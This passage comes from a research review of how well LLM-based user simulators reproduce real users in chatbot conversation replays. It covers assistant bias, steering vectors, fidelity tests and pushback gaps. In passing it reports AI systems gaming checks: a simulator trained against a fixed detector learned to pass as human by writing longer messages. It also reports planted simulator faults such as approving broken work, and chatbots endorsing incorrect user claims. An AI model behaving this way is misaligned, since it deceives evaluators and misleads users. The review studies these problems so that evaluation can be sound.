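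Look-ahead bias may also explain part of the gain. The researchers removed quotations from the conversation under test but kept the commands, and only 70 of the 600 profiles came entirely from other conversations. This is fairly harmless for a habit like omitting capitals, but a command about impatience could describe a reaction that the original chatbot provoked.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues also gave randomly chosen profiles to the simulated customers in τ-bench. The agent's success rate fell by a little over three points on average, but the change with individual simulators ranged from a rise of 7.3 points to a fall of 15.5. Some failures occurred because a writing style had changed the user's decisions. In one scenario, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking, but a simulated customer with a hesitant style agreed to cancel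 at the first offer. In a swapped-user replay, a researcher trying to change only the user's tone could unknowingly change the user's resolve as well.

### The user-role vector

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues looked for the source of assistant bias inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. They wanted to find the direction in which these numbers shift when the model takes the user's point of view.

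They selected 720 real dialogues, 30 from each of 24 categories, and had the assistant model Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each dialogue both as the user and as the assistant. Both reflections concern the same dialogue, so subtracting the activations for one from those for the other removes much of what is due to the topic. At a given layer, the user-role vector is

v = average over dialogues of (h_user − h_assistant)

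where h_user and h_assistant are the activations at the first word, or part of a word, of each reflection. To steer the model towards the user's role, the researchers add the vector to its activations h as it reads and writes:

steered h = h + α × |h| × v / |v|

The bars stand for length, so α = 0.3 adds a push 30% as long as the activations themselves.

To test how steering affects style, they had the model write requests for 100 goals, without telling it to act as a user. A judge model scored the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. The mean rose from 1.51 without steering to 3.76 with α = 0.3 at layer 11, and fell to 1.05 when they steered in the opposite direction. Further runs at the same setting scored closer to 3.4. Thirty people who rated a sample of the requests also scored the steered ones higher, at 3.77 compared with 2.23. For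 help with flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote a request for a review of the manual, an inventory of the parts and guidance on each step, while the steered model wrote a greeting and a request for help.

The vector also points away, though only modestly, from most of the 20 assistant traits the researchers tested, including "accommodating" and "cooperative". Together with the steering results, this is good evidence that assistant bias has an identifiable source in the activations.

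Steering was less useful for simulating the user's decisions. It made the model predict more often that a user would leave, but didn't make it better at recognizing why a person would. Jeong and colleagues showed the model 735 real conversations one turn at a time and asked whether the user would now leave. Steering with α = 0.3 raised the share of conversations in which it predicted a departure from 48% to 67%. It identified the right turn in 4.4% of cases both without steering and at this strength, and weaker steering raised this to 5.9% at best. Every real user had stayed for eight turns, so nearly all the predicted departures came too early. Predicted departures also rose more in conversations that had met the user's needs (from 27% to 56%) than in those where the chatbot had failed (from 52% to 69%).

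Strong steering probably exaggerates because it applies the same push throughout, regardless of context. In simulated maths tutoring, real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages and made mistakes in 10%. The unsteered simulator came fairly close, at 39% and 13%, but steering at α = 0.3 raised them to 57% and 25%. The steering vector is also an average over many users, which may be why it blurs the differences between them. When the prompt contained a profile of a student's writing style, strong steering lowered the similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5.

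A good profile raised similarity far more than steering did. Without a profile, steering at α = 0.3 raised similarity from 2.61 to 2.73. Adding a full profile and the real message lengths to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 2.57 to 3.50. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, and the right strength varies by model. At α = 0.3, Granite 3.3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes produced repeated words and meaningless text.

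### What happens in long replays

Researchers can also use the vector to measure how far an unsteered model's activations lie in the user's direction. Jeong and colleagues found that this user-role activation correlates with similarity to real users at 0.43, or 0.31 after accounting for message length. They then tracked it through 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, using the chatbot's logged messages. The activation fell as the conversations went on, whether the simulator had only a goal, some demographic facts, a writing style or a full profile.

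The gauge is imperfect, since full profiles lowered the average activation slightly even though profiles of the same type made the simulated users in RealUserSim more realistic. The researchers also didn't show that the fall in activation makes late messages less realistic. If it does, that would be a serious problem for a replay of a spiral, where the late messages matter most, because the simulated user may by then be acting like a second assistant. If the conversation becomes more agreeable and elaborate over time, the cause could be the target model's influence or the simulator's return to assistant-like behavior.

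Comparing the simulator's early and late messages for length, informality and willingness to disagree would reveal some of this. Repeating the profile may not be enough, since the simulators in these tests had their profiles in the prompt and the activation still fell. Starting from a recorded prefix would leave the simulator fewer turns to write, although the prefix would still carry the original chatbot's influence.

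### Base models

A base model has no assistant training to interfere with playing the user. The researcher gives it the conversation as a plain transcript and lets it write the user's next message. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with assistant versions of the same models. It measured how closely a set of generated messages resembles a set of human ones, with 1 meaning no detectable difference. The larger base models scored 0.95–0.97, and the assistant versions scored clearly lower.

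They also used a travel-planning task in which the user has a list of private preferences. People mentioned an average of 0.9 preferences per message, base models 0.9–1.2 and assistant versions 2.8–6.6. In one conversation, the other party opened by asking how the user was. The person and the base model each said they were fine, while the assistant version began stating its requirements for the trip.

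A base model can't simply be told whom to play, so the profile has to be text that such a person might have written, such as a first-person life story or a sample of their earlier messages. Kang and colleagues report that base models sometimes drift into unrelated text and stop following the person's intentions in long conversations. They also aren't always better at predicting real users. Naous and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real messages. On WildChat, given a summary of what the user wanted, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 48.1 and the assistant version scored 21.4. The two studies used different prompts and measures, which may account for the disagreement.

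Kang and colleagues' remedy is to have a base model draft several messages and an assistant model pick one without rewriting it. This tandem kept nearly all the base model's variety. Its order of conversational moves, such as asking for something and then giving a detail, was also the closest to people's. Most of these tests had models write only the next message, so they give little evidence of how a tandem would perform in a long live replay.

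Both base and assistant models struggle to play someone with less knowledge than they have. The bookkeeper has school-level physics, but the model's training has effectively covered the textbooks, so it may identify a flaw in the theory of gravity that the real bookkeeper would miss.

### Models trained on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained a base model on the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. The model learned to write each user message from a general summary of what the user wanted and any conversation so far, and to produce a marker when the user left. Starting from an assistant model gave worse results. The larger of their two models, UserLM-8b, stayed in the user's role in 94% of the first trap's conversations and kept to its question in 95% of the second's. It scored 64 out of 100 for ending conversations where the real user had, on a scale that penalises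 both missed and false endings. The prompted assistants scored between 1 and 15.

The choice of simulator greatly affected how well an assistant appeared to perform. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, which is plausible, but no people played the user on these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b gave somewhat less of the necessary information than the prompted models and was much more likely to add extra requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Some of the 17-point drop may therefore come from the simulator describing tasks incompletely or making them harder.

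In October 2026, Gul and colleagues released a successor, UserLM-2.0. After similar training on users' messages, they rewarded the model for conveying all its requirements, stopping at the right time and passing as human. They tested whether it passed as human with a detector that they retrained every 25 steps. With a fixed detector, the model had quickly learned to pass by writing longer messages in shorter conversations.

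They call a simulated conversation valid if it conveys at least 80% of the requirements, ends properly, avoids basic errors and gets past at least one of the three detectors.

| | Requirements conveyed | Passes as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
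| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

SFTUser-14B is another model trained on WildChat users. It comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which studied how the choice of simulator affects assistants trained with it.

UserLM-2.0 is a big improvement, but its conversations are recognisable. A detector trained specifically to spot them gave them an average 9.4% chance of being real, compared with 25.3% for the version before the reward training. Its training conversations had at most five user messages and always used the same assistant model. When it had seven requirements to convey, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid. It may do well in a short replay, but we shouldn't assume it can play a user like Brooks for weeks.

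Other user-trained models are designed to capture what people think as well as what they write. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. It also trained its simulator to show 13 realistic behaviours, such as changing its requirements partway through. With a fixed GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, real users succeeded 63.6% of the time, and users played by leading assistant models succeeded 82.4–84.4% of the time. The purpose-built simulators' success rates were within 10.3 points of the human figure. The 13 behaviours could be a problem if one of them resembles the pattern under study.

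A simulator trained for one type of writing may be useless for another. *HumanLM* (2026) describes a simulator trained to match states such as a person's stance and emotions. In a test with 111 people, participants said its replies to Reddit posts were more likely to share their own stance. But when Gul and colleagues used the released version for chatbot conversations, only 0.2% were valid.

### When the simulator is related to the target model

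Using the target model as the simulator is convenient, but it gives both sides of the conversation the same habits. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when copies of a model talked to each other, conversations with the same opening gradually moved towards an end state typical of that model. This also happened with neutral roles and on repeated runs. If the target model plays the user in a replay, a drift towards its typical end state could easily be mistaken for a spiral that it would produce with people.

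Benchmark scores show less sign of a family effect. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent and changed the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.8% of tasks with GPT-4o as the customer and 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Scores also varied less from run to run when GPT-4o played the customer. Replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 changed the success rate by nearly nine points, so sharing a model family is a poor predictor of how a simulated user will affect a score. Success rates are also too coarse to reliably show whether two related models are encouraging each other in a bad idea.

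The judge model could create another conflict, because a model may favour text that resembles its own. In the RealUserSim fidelity test, GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both parties and judged the result. Tennenholtz and colleagues took more care. They repeated their work with a second family of simulators and had GPT-5.6, a model from a third family, rescore some of the results.

Using several model families helps, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share errors. In *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), six simulators from four families answered survey questions as residents of 12 countries. Errors common to all six made up 58% of the total error variance. About two-thirds of this common part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between countries.

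By the same logic, comparing two simulated users with each other should remove some of the simulator's bias. In the surveys, this reduced the average error only from 20 to 17 percentage points. Even after Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of country comparisons on which the simulators disagreed most, 55% of the remaining comparisons that the human data could settle were wrong by more than ten points. Bias may be even harder to remove in replays, because a bias that grows as the simulator and the target model respond to each other may not affect both simulated users equally.

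### A decision guide

The best choice depends on which part of the user's behaviour the replay most needs to preserve.

| What matters most | Try first | Check for |
|---|---|---|
| Many exact facts and conditions, as in customer service or coding | A prompted assistant model from another family than the target, with observed habits in its profile | Revealing everything at once, giving in too easily, never leaving |
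| Natural wording and pace in a short chat | A user-trained model such as UserLM-2.0 | Missing requirements, invented demands |
| The voice of one person who left many earlier messages | A base model in tandem with an assistant model | Unrelated text, forgotten aims |
| Gradual change over a long conversation | Two different types of simulator, given the same profile | Late messages that sound like an assistant |

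The last row is the least certain, because none of these models has been shown to stay realistic for hundreds of turns. If the pattern differs between the two simulators, the researcher can't yet tell what causes it, and even if it matches, both simulators may share an error.

Steering is more useful as a test than as a way to build the final simulator. A researcher could run the same replay with an open model at α = 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If the pattern's frequency changes a lot as the simulated user becomes less like an assistant, assistant bias is probably affecting the result.

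Cost can also matter, because each cell of the comparison needs many runs. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing separately how a simulator behaves and whether it suits the intended use. Here, that means running same-model replays with each candidate on a few logs set aside for testing, at the full length the study requires. If no candidate stays in character that long, the replay should be shorter.

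## Checking that simulated users write and behave as the real ones did

Before relying on a simulator in a replay, the researcher has to compare it with people. Logs of real conversations allow several comparisons, of which the easiest is the weakest. Most of these test level fidelity, which means that simulated users do something about as often as real users do. Researchers need separate tests for effect fidelity, which means that simulated users change their behaviour as much as real users do when the chatbot's behaviour changes.

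### Predicting the next message

The easiest check is to show the simulator the start of a real conversation and compare its next message with the one the person sent. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues did this with WildChat conversations in *Real or Robotic* (2024). Each simulator read a person's opening message and the chatbot's reply, then wrote the person's second message or indicated that the person would have left. They ran nine models with 46 prompts each on 2,000 English conversations, producing 828,000 responses. They measured 21 properties of the messages, including length, sentiment and parts of speech, and correlated the simulated values with the real ones.

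The correlations were low, but people did little better. Twelve people who had written none of the conversations attempted the same task 1,273 times. They matched the original users' vocabulary, meaning and style about as closely as the models did, and were clearly better only in grammar. A conversation can continue in many ways, so a message that differs from the logged one may still be realistic. The models failed more clearly at deciding when to leave. They continued the conversation in 87.1–98.6% of cases, and all nine were worse than random guessing at predicting which users would leave, while the human writers were better than random guessing.

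Because a user could continue in many ways, a test can allow the simulator several guesses. *Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025), which contains 160 sessions from an academic search engine, allows ten guesses at the user's next query or message. The score rewards guesses close in meaning to what the user actually wrote, especially near the top of the list, and penalises near-duplicates. In the conversational version, the user's messages may be easier to predict than in an ordinary chat, because a language model wrote the chatbot's replies afterwards, with the user's upcoming messages in its prompt, to steer the conversation towards them.

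Like other fixed-prefix replays, next-message tests miss errors that build up over a conversation. A simulator that is slightly too agreeable may look fine on any one message, but in a live replay each agreeable message makes the target model more likely to continue in the same direction, which gives the simulator more to agree with.

### Comparing populations

Population-level fidelity is how closely simulated users as a group resemble real users as a group, whether or not any simulated user resembles a particular person. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people use a chatbot to plan trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill. These people held 2,124 conversations, and simulated users with 85 profiles held 1,856. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

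| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Gave no feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Were polite, rather than neutral | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| User tokens per turn | 37 | 178 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |

Real people talked to models from several developers, whose replies averaged 1,308 tokens, while simulated users talked only to GPT models, whose replies averaged 496. This may explain the difference in turns, but it is unlikely to explain the differences in politeness or promises.

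Averages can also match by accident. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains, such as travel planning and mental health. The real users averaged 7.01 turns and 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, playing a persona suited to each task, also averaged 7.01 turns, but it wrote 2,102 words. The matching number of turns means little, because the simulators had to stop between turns four and ten. Across the 16 domains, GPT-5.2's turn counts correlated with the real ones at −0.28, so it tended to take more turns in domains where real users took fewer. UserLM-8b's average of 7.43 turns was slightly further from the real one, but its correlation across domains was 0.66.

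The personas also made one difference from real users larger. Liu and colleagues recorded how often users mentioned their age, health, relationships, plans and similar matters. On a scale where 0 means the same distribution as real users, GPT-5.2 scored 58.0 as a generic user and 91.5 with a persona suited to the task. It seems to have volunteered the details in its persona.

Counting one behaviour at a time can miss unusual combinations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe the user in each conversation under six headings, including how the user makes requests, gives background and responds to answers. The researchers converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If simulated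 users behave like real ones, each cluster should contain the same share of the simulated users as of the real ones. A simulator can fail by leaving out behaviour that is common among people, or by adding behaviour that is rare among them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both errors in one number, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

No sample of people exactly matches another, so Mehri and colleagues also paired each real user with another who had a similar goal. The difference within these pairs gives a floor for judging the 24 simulators the team tested, each on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing tasks from WildChat.

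| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM (opinion version) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, the furthest from people | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, the best simulators differed from real users about nine times as much as real users differed from each other, and on writing they differed about twenty times as much. UserLM-8b's lead on writing may be partly due to its training on WildChat, which overlaps with the test conversations.

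The result depends heavily on what the researcher compares. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, all the simulators appeared close to real users, because people and simulators with the same task use much the same words. The clusters seem to capture behaviour. Given three descriptions, two from the same cluster, 15 people picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

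A population of simulated users can resemble real users overall even when its individual members are unrealistic. HumanLM came close to the best score on coding here, yet almost none of its chatbot conversations passed Gul and colleagues' test of validity. Mehri and colleagues also found that mixing two simulators with complementary habits brings the population closer to real users than either simulator alone. Mixing helps in estimating an average, but it doesn't make any one simulated user more like the person in the log.

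### Human or machine

A judge can also read a transcript and decide whether a person wrote the user's side. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as judges on 795 conversations from four public collections. Because judges have biases, the benchmark also compares human text with human text and simulated text with simulated text as controls. If a judge consistently rates one of two human transcripts as more human, it is responding to something other than whether a person wrote them.

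Simulators that the judges found realistic sometimes differed from people in how varied their vocabulary was, and changing the judge could change the ranking of closely matched simulators. The benchmark's assistant also follows the course of the logged conversation, so the test doesn't show how a simulator behaves when a new chatbot takes the conversation in a different direction.

Even a perfect score would not show that a simulated user resembles the particular person it replaces. A simulated user could pass as human by being brusque, careless with spelling and quick to leave, and still be nothing like the bookkeeper who asked about the planets.

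### One particular user, and the ranking of models

A same-model replay needs individual-level fidelity: each simulated user must keep the goal, requirements and habits of the person it copies. Researchers check this by comparing each replay with its original log, but even a faithful copy should depart from the log when the chatbot does something it didn't do there.

Simulated users are meant to stand in for people when evaluating chatbots, so the last check is whether both rank the same set of chatbots in the same order. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses 909 annotated conversations between people and chatbots, on maths tutoring and document writing. The best simulators had profiles of the user's background and message style. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments on both tasks, where 1 would mean the same order.

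A simulator's ratings are useful only if it can express dissatisfaction. In Wang and colleagues' study, simulated users gave the chatbot full marks for practicality in 99.7% of conversations, compared with 59.1% for real people.

A simulator can also rank models correctly but get the size of the differences between them wrong, which matters for attribution. Suppose a pattern appears in 60%, 40% and 20% of conversations when people talk to three models, and in 12%, 11% and 10% when simulated users do. The order is the same, but the difference between the first and last models has fallen from 40 points to two. A correct ranking also gives little indication of why the simulated results match the real ones, so the match may not hold for other chatbots or other patterns.

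### Ten deliberate faults

Zhou and colleagues tested whether checks like these would detect a bad simulator. They took real sessions in which people and agents made things such as web apps, games and documents, and replayed them with GPT-5.6-Terra as the user. They replayed each session once normally and also ran replays that each had a deliberate fault in the simulator's instructions, profile or turn limit. The agent, the opening message and the starting files stayed the same.

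They then applied tests adapted from three earlier projects: SimulatorArena, the simulation toolkit VISTA, and Wu and colleagues' SWE-Together. They counted a project's tests as catching a fault if the faulty users reliably scored below the normal ones on at least one of its measures.

| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
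| Loses the firm requirements in its profile | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Writes in a different style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Switches language | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Acts as the agent's fellow debugger | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| States all requirements at the start | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Stops early | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Approves broken work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
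| Stays annoyed whatever the agent does | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Favours one particular agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |

SimulatorArena's and SWE-Together's tests caught six faults each, and VISTA's caught five. None caught favouritism, although the favouritism changed the favoured agent's score and rank. The User-Sim Index, a measure from customer-service research, was only slightly better than chance at separating simulated users that favoured an agent from normal ones.

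The combined scores did worse than the individual measures. When a normal simulated user was paired with one told to approve broken work, the normal user got the higher combined score in only 34% of pairs with SimulatorArena's tests, 37% with VISTA's and 29% with SWE-Together's. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of replays, all three combined scores ranked the groups that approved broken work above the normal groups almost every time. A user who approves everything is polite, stays on topic and makes few corrections, which raises its scores on several of the measures. A researcher who kept only the best-scoring replays would therefore be left with the least critical users, which is about the worst selection for studying how a chatbot and a user come to agree on a false theory.

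People did little better when they had to pick the faulty replay from a pair. They were right 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They scored 51% for users who stopped early and only 68% for users who switched language. A change of language is hard to overlook, so these raters may not have known what counted as a fault, and clearer instructions or more training might have helped.

### Three levels

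Zhou and colleagues then built their own set of tests, with three levels. The top level measures how closely a ranking of agents based on simulated users' reactions matches one based on real users' reactions. A language model labels each of the simulated user's reactions. An agent gains a point when the user accepts its work or stops, and loses one when the user corrects or rejects it. The researchers divide the agent's total by the number of reactions to get a satisfaction score, then rank the agents by that score.

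The population level averages four measures. One compares simple statistics, such as message length and number of turns. Another compares how much of the information in a conversation comes from the user. A third, the action overlap, compares how often users do things like reporting a bug, refining a request or telling the agent to proceed:

action overlap = 100 × sum over actions of min(p_sim, p_real)

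where p_sim and p_real are an action's shares of simulated and real user messages. If real messages are 40% refinements, 30% bug reports and 30% approvals, and simulated ones are 50%, 10% and 40%, the overlap is 40 + 10 + 30 = 80.

The fourth measure, outcome sensitivity, concerns how users respond to errors. For each group of users,

Δ = P(negative reply | the agent made an error) − P(negative reply | no error)

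and the score is

outcome sensitivity = 100 × (1 − |Δ_sim − Δ_real| / 2)

The calculation uses only replies that are clearly positive or negative, and only errors that the software itself reports, such as a failed command.

Of these checks, this one comes closest to effect fidelity, but its formula is lenient. If real users reply negatively to 80% of errors and 50% of other turns, Δ_real is 0.3. A simulator that replies negatively 60% of the time, whether or not there was an error, has a Δ_sim of 0 but still scores 85 out of 100. The population level averages four measures, so this lowers the overall score by less than four points. Outcome sensitivity also failed in the test where it should have been most useful. Users who approved broken work scored better than normal users in 88% of comparisons.

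Action overlap detected these users only when they made up the whole population. When a quarter of the users approved broken work, the population usually looked more like real people than one without any such users. The normal simulated users presumably objected more often than people do, so a few undeserved approvals brought the average closer to the human one. The normal replays were also longer than the real sessions, and stopping them early improved the population scores.

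The individual-level checks are meant to catch differences that don't show up in such averages. Language models check whether each simulated user pursued the original goal, kept the firm requirements, and matched the person's style and standards of judgment. In one normal replay, the profile required an image in 8K resolution, but the simulated user accepted a much smaller one. In another, the real user had complained that a program for gamers was "just like not updating", but the simulated user told the agent which line of code to fix. Across all replays with this simulator, simulated users' messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as real users' messages.

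Together, the three levels caught all ten faults, which is better than the earlier tests did. But Zhou and colleagues designed both the faults and the tests, and some of the faults lowered the scores only slightly. The individual checks are too imprecise to sort good replays from bad. The best of them would have had to exclude 90% of the normal replays to exclude 95% of those with individual-level faults.

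The researchers then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions. Three were different language models with profiles that Zhou and colleagues had extracted from the logs. Each simulator's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores on the three levels.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena method, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
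| Profile, GPT-5.6-Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6-Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led at all three levels. The SimulatorArena method ranked the nine agents most accurately, although its simulated users matched the real ones less closely than those of Sonnet 5 or Terra did. The reported rank correlations imply that it ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, against 26 for Sonnet 5. Nine agents are too few for that difference to be strong evidence that it ranks agents better. The population scores come from the same 351 sessions as the replays, so they measure how well a simulator reproduces these users, not how well it would reproduce new ones.

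Individual fidelity raises a separate problem for attribution, because the simulated user is compared with the whole log, including choices the original agent may have influenced. One real user wanted to start a YouTube channel but had no topic in mind, and settled on alternate history, apparently at the agent's suggestion. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The new test classed this as a major change of goal, while VISTA's and SWE-Together's tests gave it full scores. But the opening message didn't mention a topic, and a real person who heard different suggestions might well have chosen differently too. By the same standard, a simulated Brooks who asked about pi, got a sober answer and left would count as a poor copy. For spirals, the comparison should therefore cover only what belongs in the user's profile.

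### When annoyance becomes a trait

One of the ten faults is a form of look-ahead bias, like the "easily frustrated" label in the customer-support logs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately wrote profiles that turned annoyance with the original agent into a lasting trait. The simulated users then distrusted every agent and kept asking for corrections, even when the work met all the requirements.

The fault showed clearly in some scores and barely in others. Faulty users made about seven more corrections per replay, and their action overlap was worse in 99% of comparisons. The rank correlation between the agents' ranking and the real one fell by 0.06. But when style and standards were compared with the original user's, the normal user scored better in only 55% of pairs. On outcome sensitivity, the faulty population did better than the normal one 91% of the time. Human raters picked out the faulty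 user 51% of the time.

The individual check probably did badly because the real user was annoyed in the log too. A simulated user who is annoyed with everyone resembles that person unless someone checks what caused the annoyance. A same-model replay could miss the fault for the same reason, since the original agent would give the simulated user many reasons to complain.

Ordinary profiles can contain similar errors. Zhou and colleagues' profile of a user building a voice assistant listed two specific speech programs as requirements, but the agent had chosen those programs. The user had asked only for accurate speech models that could run without a graphics card.

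A researcher can use the same method on a small scale by giving a simulator the fault that would most damage a particular study, then seeing whether the planned checks detect it. In a study of a spiral, the fault might be accepting every compliment. If the scores stay the same or improve with the fault added, a good score for the study's actual simulator is no evidence that it lacks the fault.

### What a realism rating is worth

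Many evaluations check their simulated users much less thoroughly. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations, scoring them on behaviours such as encouraging dependence or helping users to think for themselves. To check the simulator, the project's own experts rated how realistic the simulated users were and how much pressure they put on the target model.

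Such ratings can rule out simulated users who are obviously artificial or who never create the situation under test. They also give some support to comparisons between models, because each model faces the same type of pressure in conversations that experts find believable. In a separate review, most experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases, but this is evidence about the scoring of the chatbots, not about the users.

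The ratings don't show whether real users would behave this way, or how often. ImpactBench gives its simulated user a hidden goal of making the target model fail, along with instructions for particular turns, such as repeating a request or disputing the last answer. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses. The models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests designed to provoke it, but we can't assume they would avoid it at the same rate in ordinary conversations. We also can't use this figure to separate the user's contribution from the model's, because the researchers decided in advance how hard the user would push.

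## Checking that simulated users react to the assistant as real ones do

A live replay soon departs from the log, and the simulated user then answers messages the real user never saw. At that point, how much real users' behaviour changes with the chatbot's behaviour matters more than how often they object or leave on average. A simulator can match the average but still misjudge that change. In this invented example, the percentages show how often users push back after the chatbot challenges or endorses something they said.

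| | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 30% | 10% |
| Simulated users | 20% | 20% |

If the logs contain as many challenges as endorsements, real and simulated users both push back 20% of the time, and a test of level fidelity finds nothing wrong. But if a chatbot that challenges everything replaced one that endorses everything, real users would go from pushing back 10% of the time to 30%, while the simulated users wouldn't change. The chatbot's agreement would then seem to have no influence on the simulated users. A simulator whose users push back 50% of the time after challenges and 30% after endorsements would show far too much pushback overall, but it would get the 20-point change right.

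Two earlier checks come close to measuring whether simulated users react to the assistant as real ones do. Kim and colleagues' adaptation test compared agents that repeated or avoided the original agent's mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues' outcome sensitivity score compares how users respond to errors. Neither covers a chatbot's agreement or disagreement with the user, which a spiral seems to depend on.

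### The stance gap

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) measured this reaction in WildChat. The study uses 868 chatbot replies that clearly challenged a position the user had stated as their own, and 953 that endorsed one. Each reply comes from a different conversation, and none comes in the middle of an existing dispute. A language model labelled the chatbot's stance without seeing what the user wrote next.

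As in Ivey and colleagues' test, each simulator then wrote the user's next message or indicated that the user would leave. A judge model labelled the real and simulated messages without knowing which were which. Pushback meant doubting, disputing or rejecting what the chatbot had said, or insisting on one's own position. The stance gap, D, compares the change in simulated users with the change in real ones:

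Δ = P(pushback | challenge) − P(pushback | endorsement)

D = Δ_sim − Δ_real

A negative D means the simulator changes less than people do. If a simulator pushes back too often, but by the same amount in both situations, the excess cancels out.

Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6-Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Its D is therefore −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to −0.08. Some other simulators came closer to real users.

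| | After a challenge | After an endorsement | D | Average excess pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | | |
| GPT-6-Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 | 12.8 points |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 | 15.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 | 26.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 | 18.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 | −5.0 points |

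Each simulator's D uses the real users from the conversations it was tested on, so those users' rates can differ slightly from the top row. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back about twice as often as people did, and its rate differed by about 20 points between the two situations, compared with 12 for people. Haiku pushed back at the rate closest to people's. But each Claude model was tested on only 200 conversations, so Haiku's D can't be distinguished from Luna's or from zero.

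Luna did sometimes respond to challenges by telling the chatbot that it had misread the request. It did this in 21.2% of cases, with phrases like "I meant", compared with 5.7% for real users. A language model labelled 40 of these messages, and by its labels about half repeated the same demand in other words. The other half reinterpreted the request, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned. Counting 30–50% of such messages as pushback would put D between −0.08 and −0.05, and counting all of them would raise it to +0.03. So Luna does respond to challenges, but often by clearing up a misunderstanding where a person would disagree.

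### A believer who corrects the theory

Huang then asked a judge model whether the chatbot's position was correct. That position was the chatbot's objection if it had challenged the user, or the user's claim if it had endorsed one.

| Chatbot's reply | Real users who push back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Incorrect challenge | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement of a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
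| Endorsement of an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

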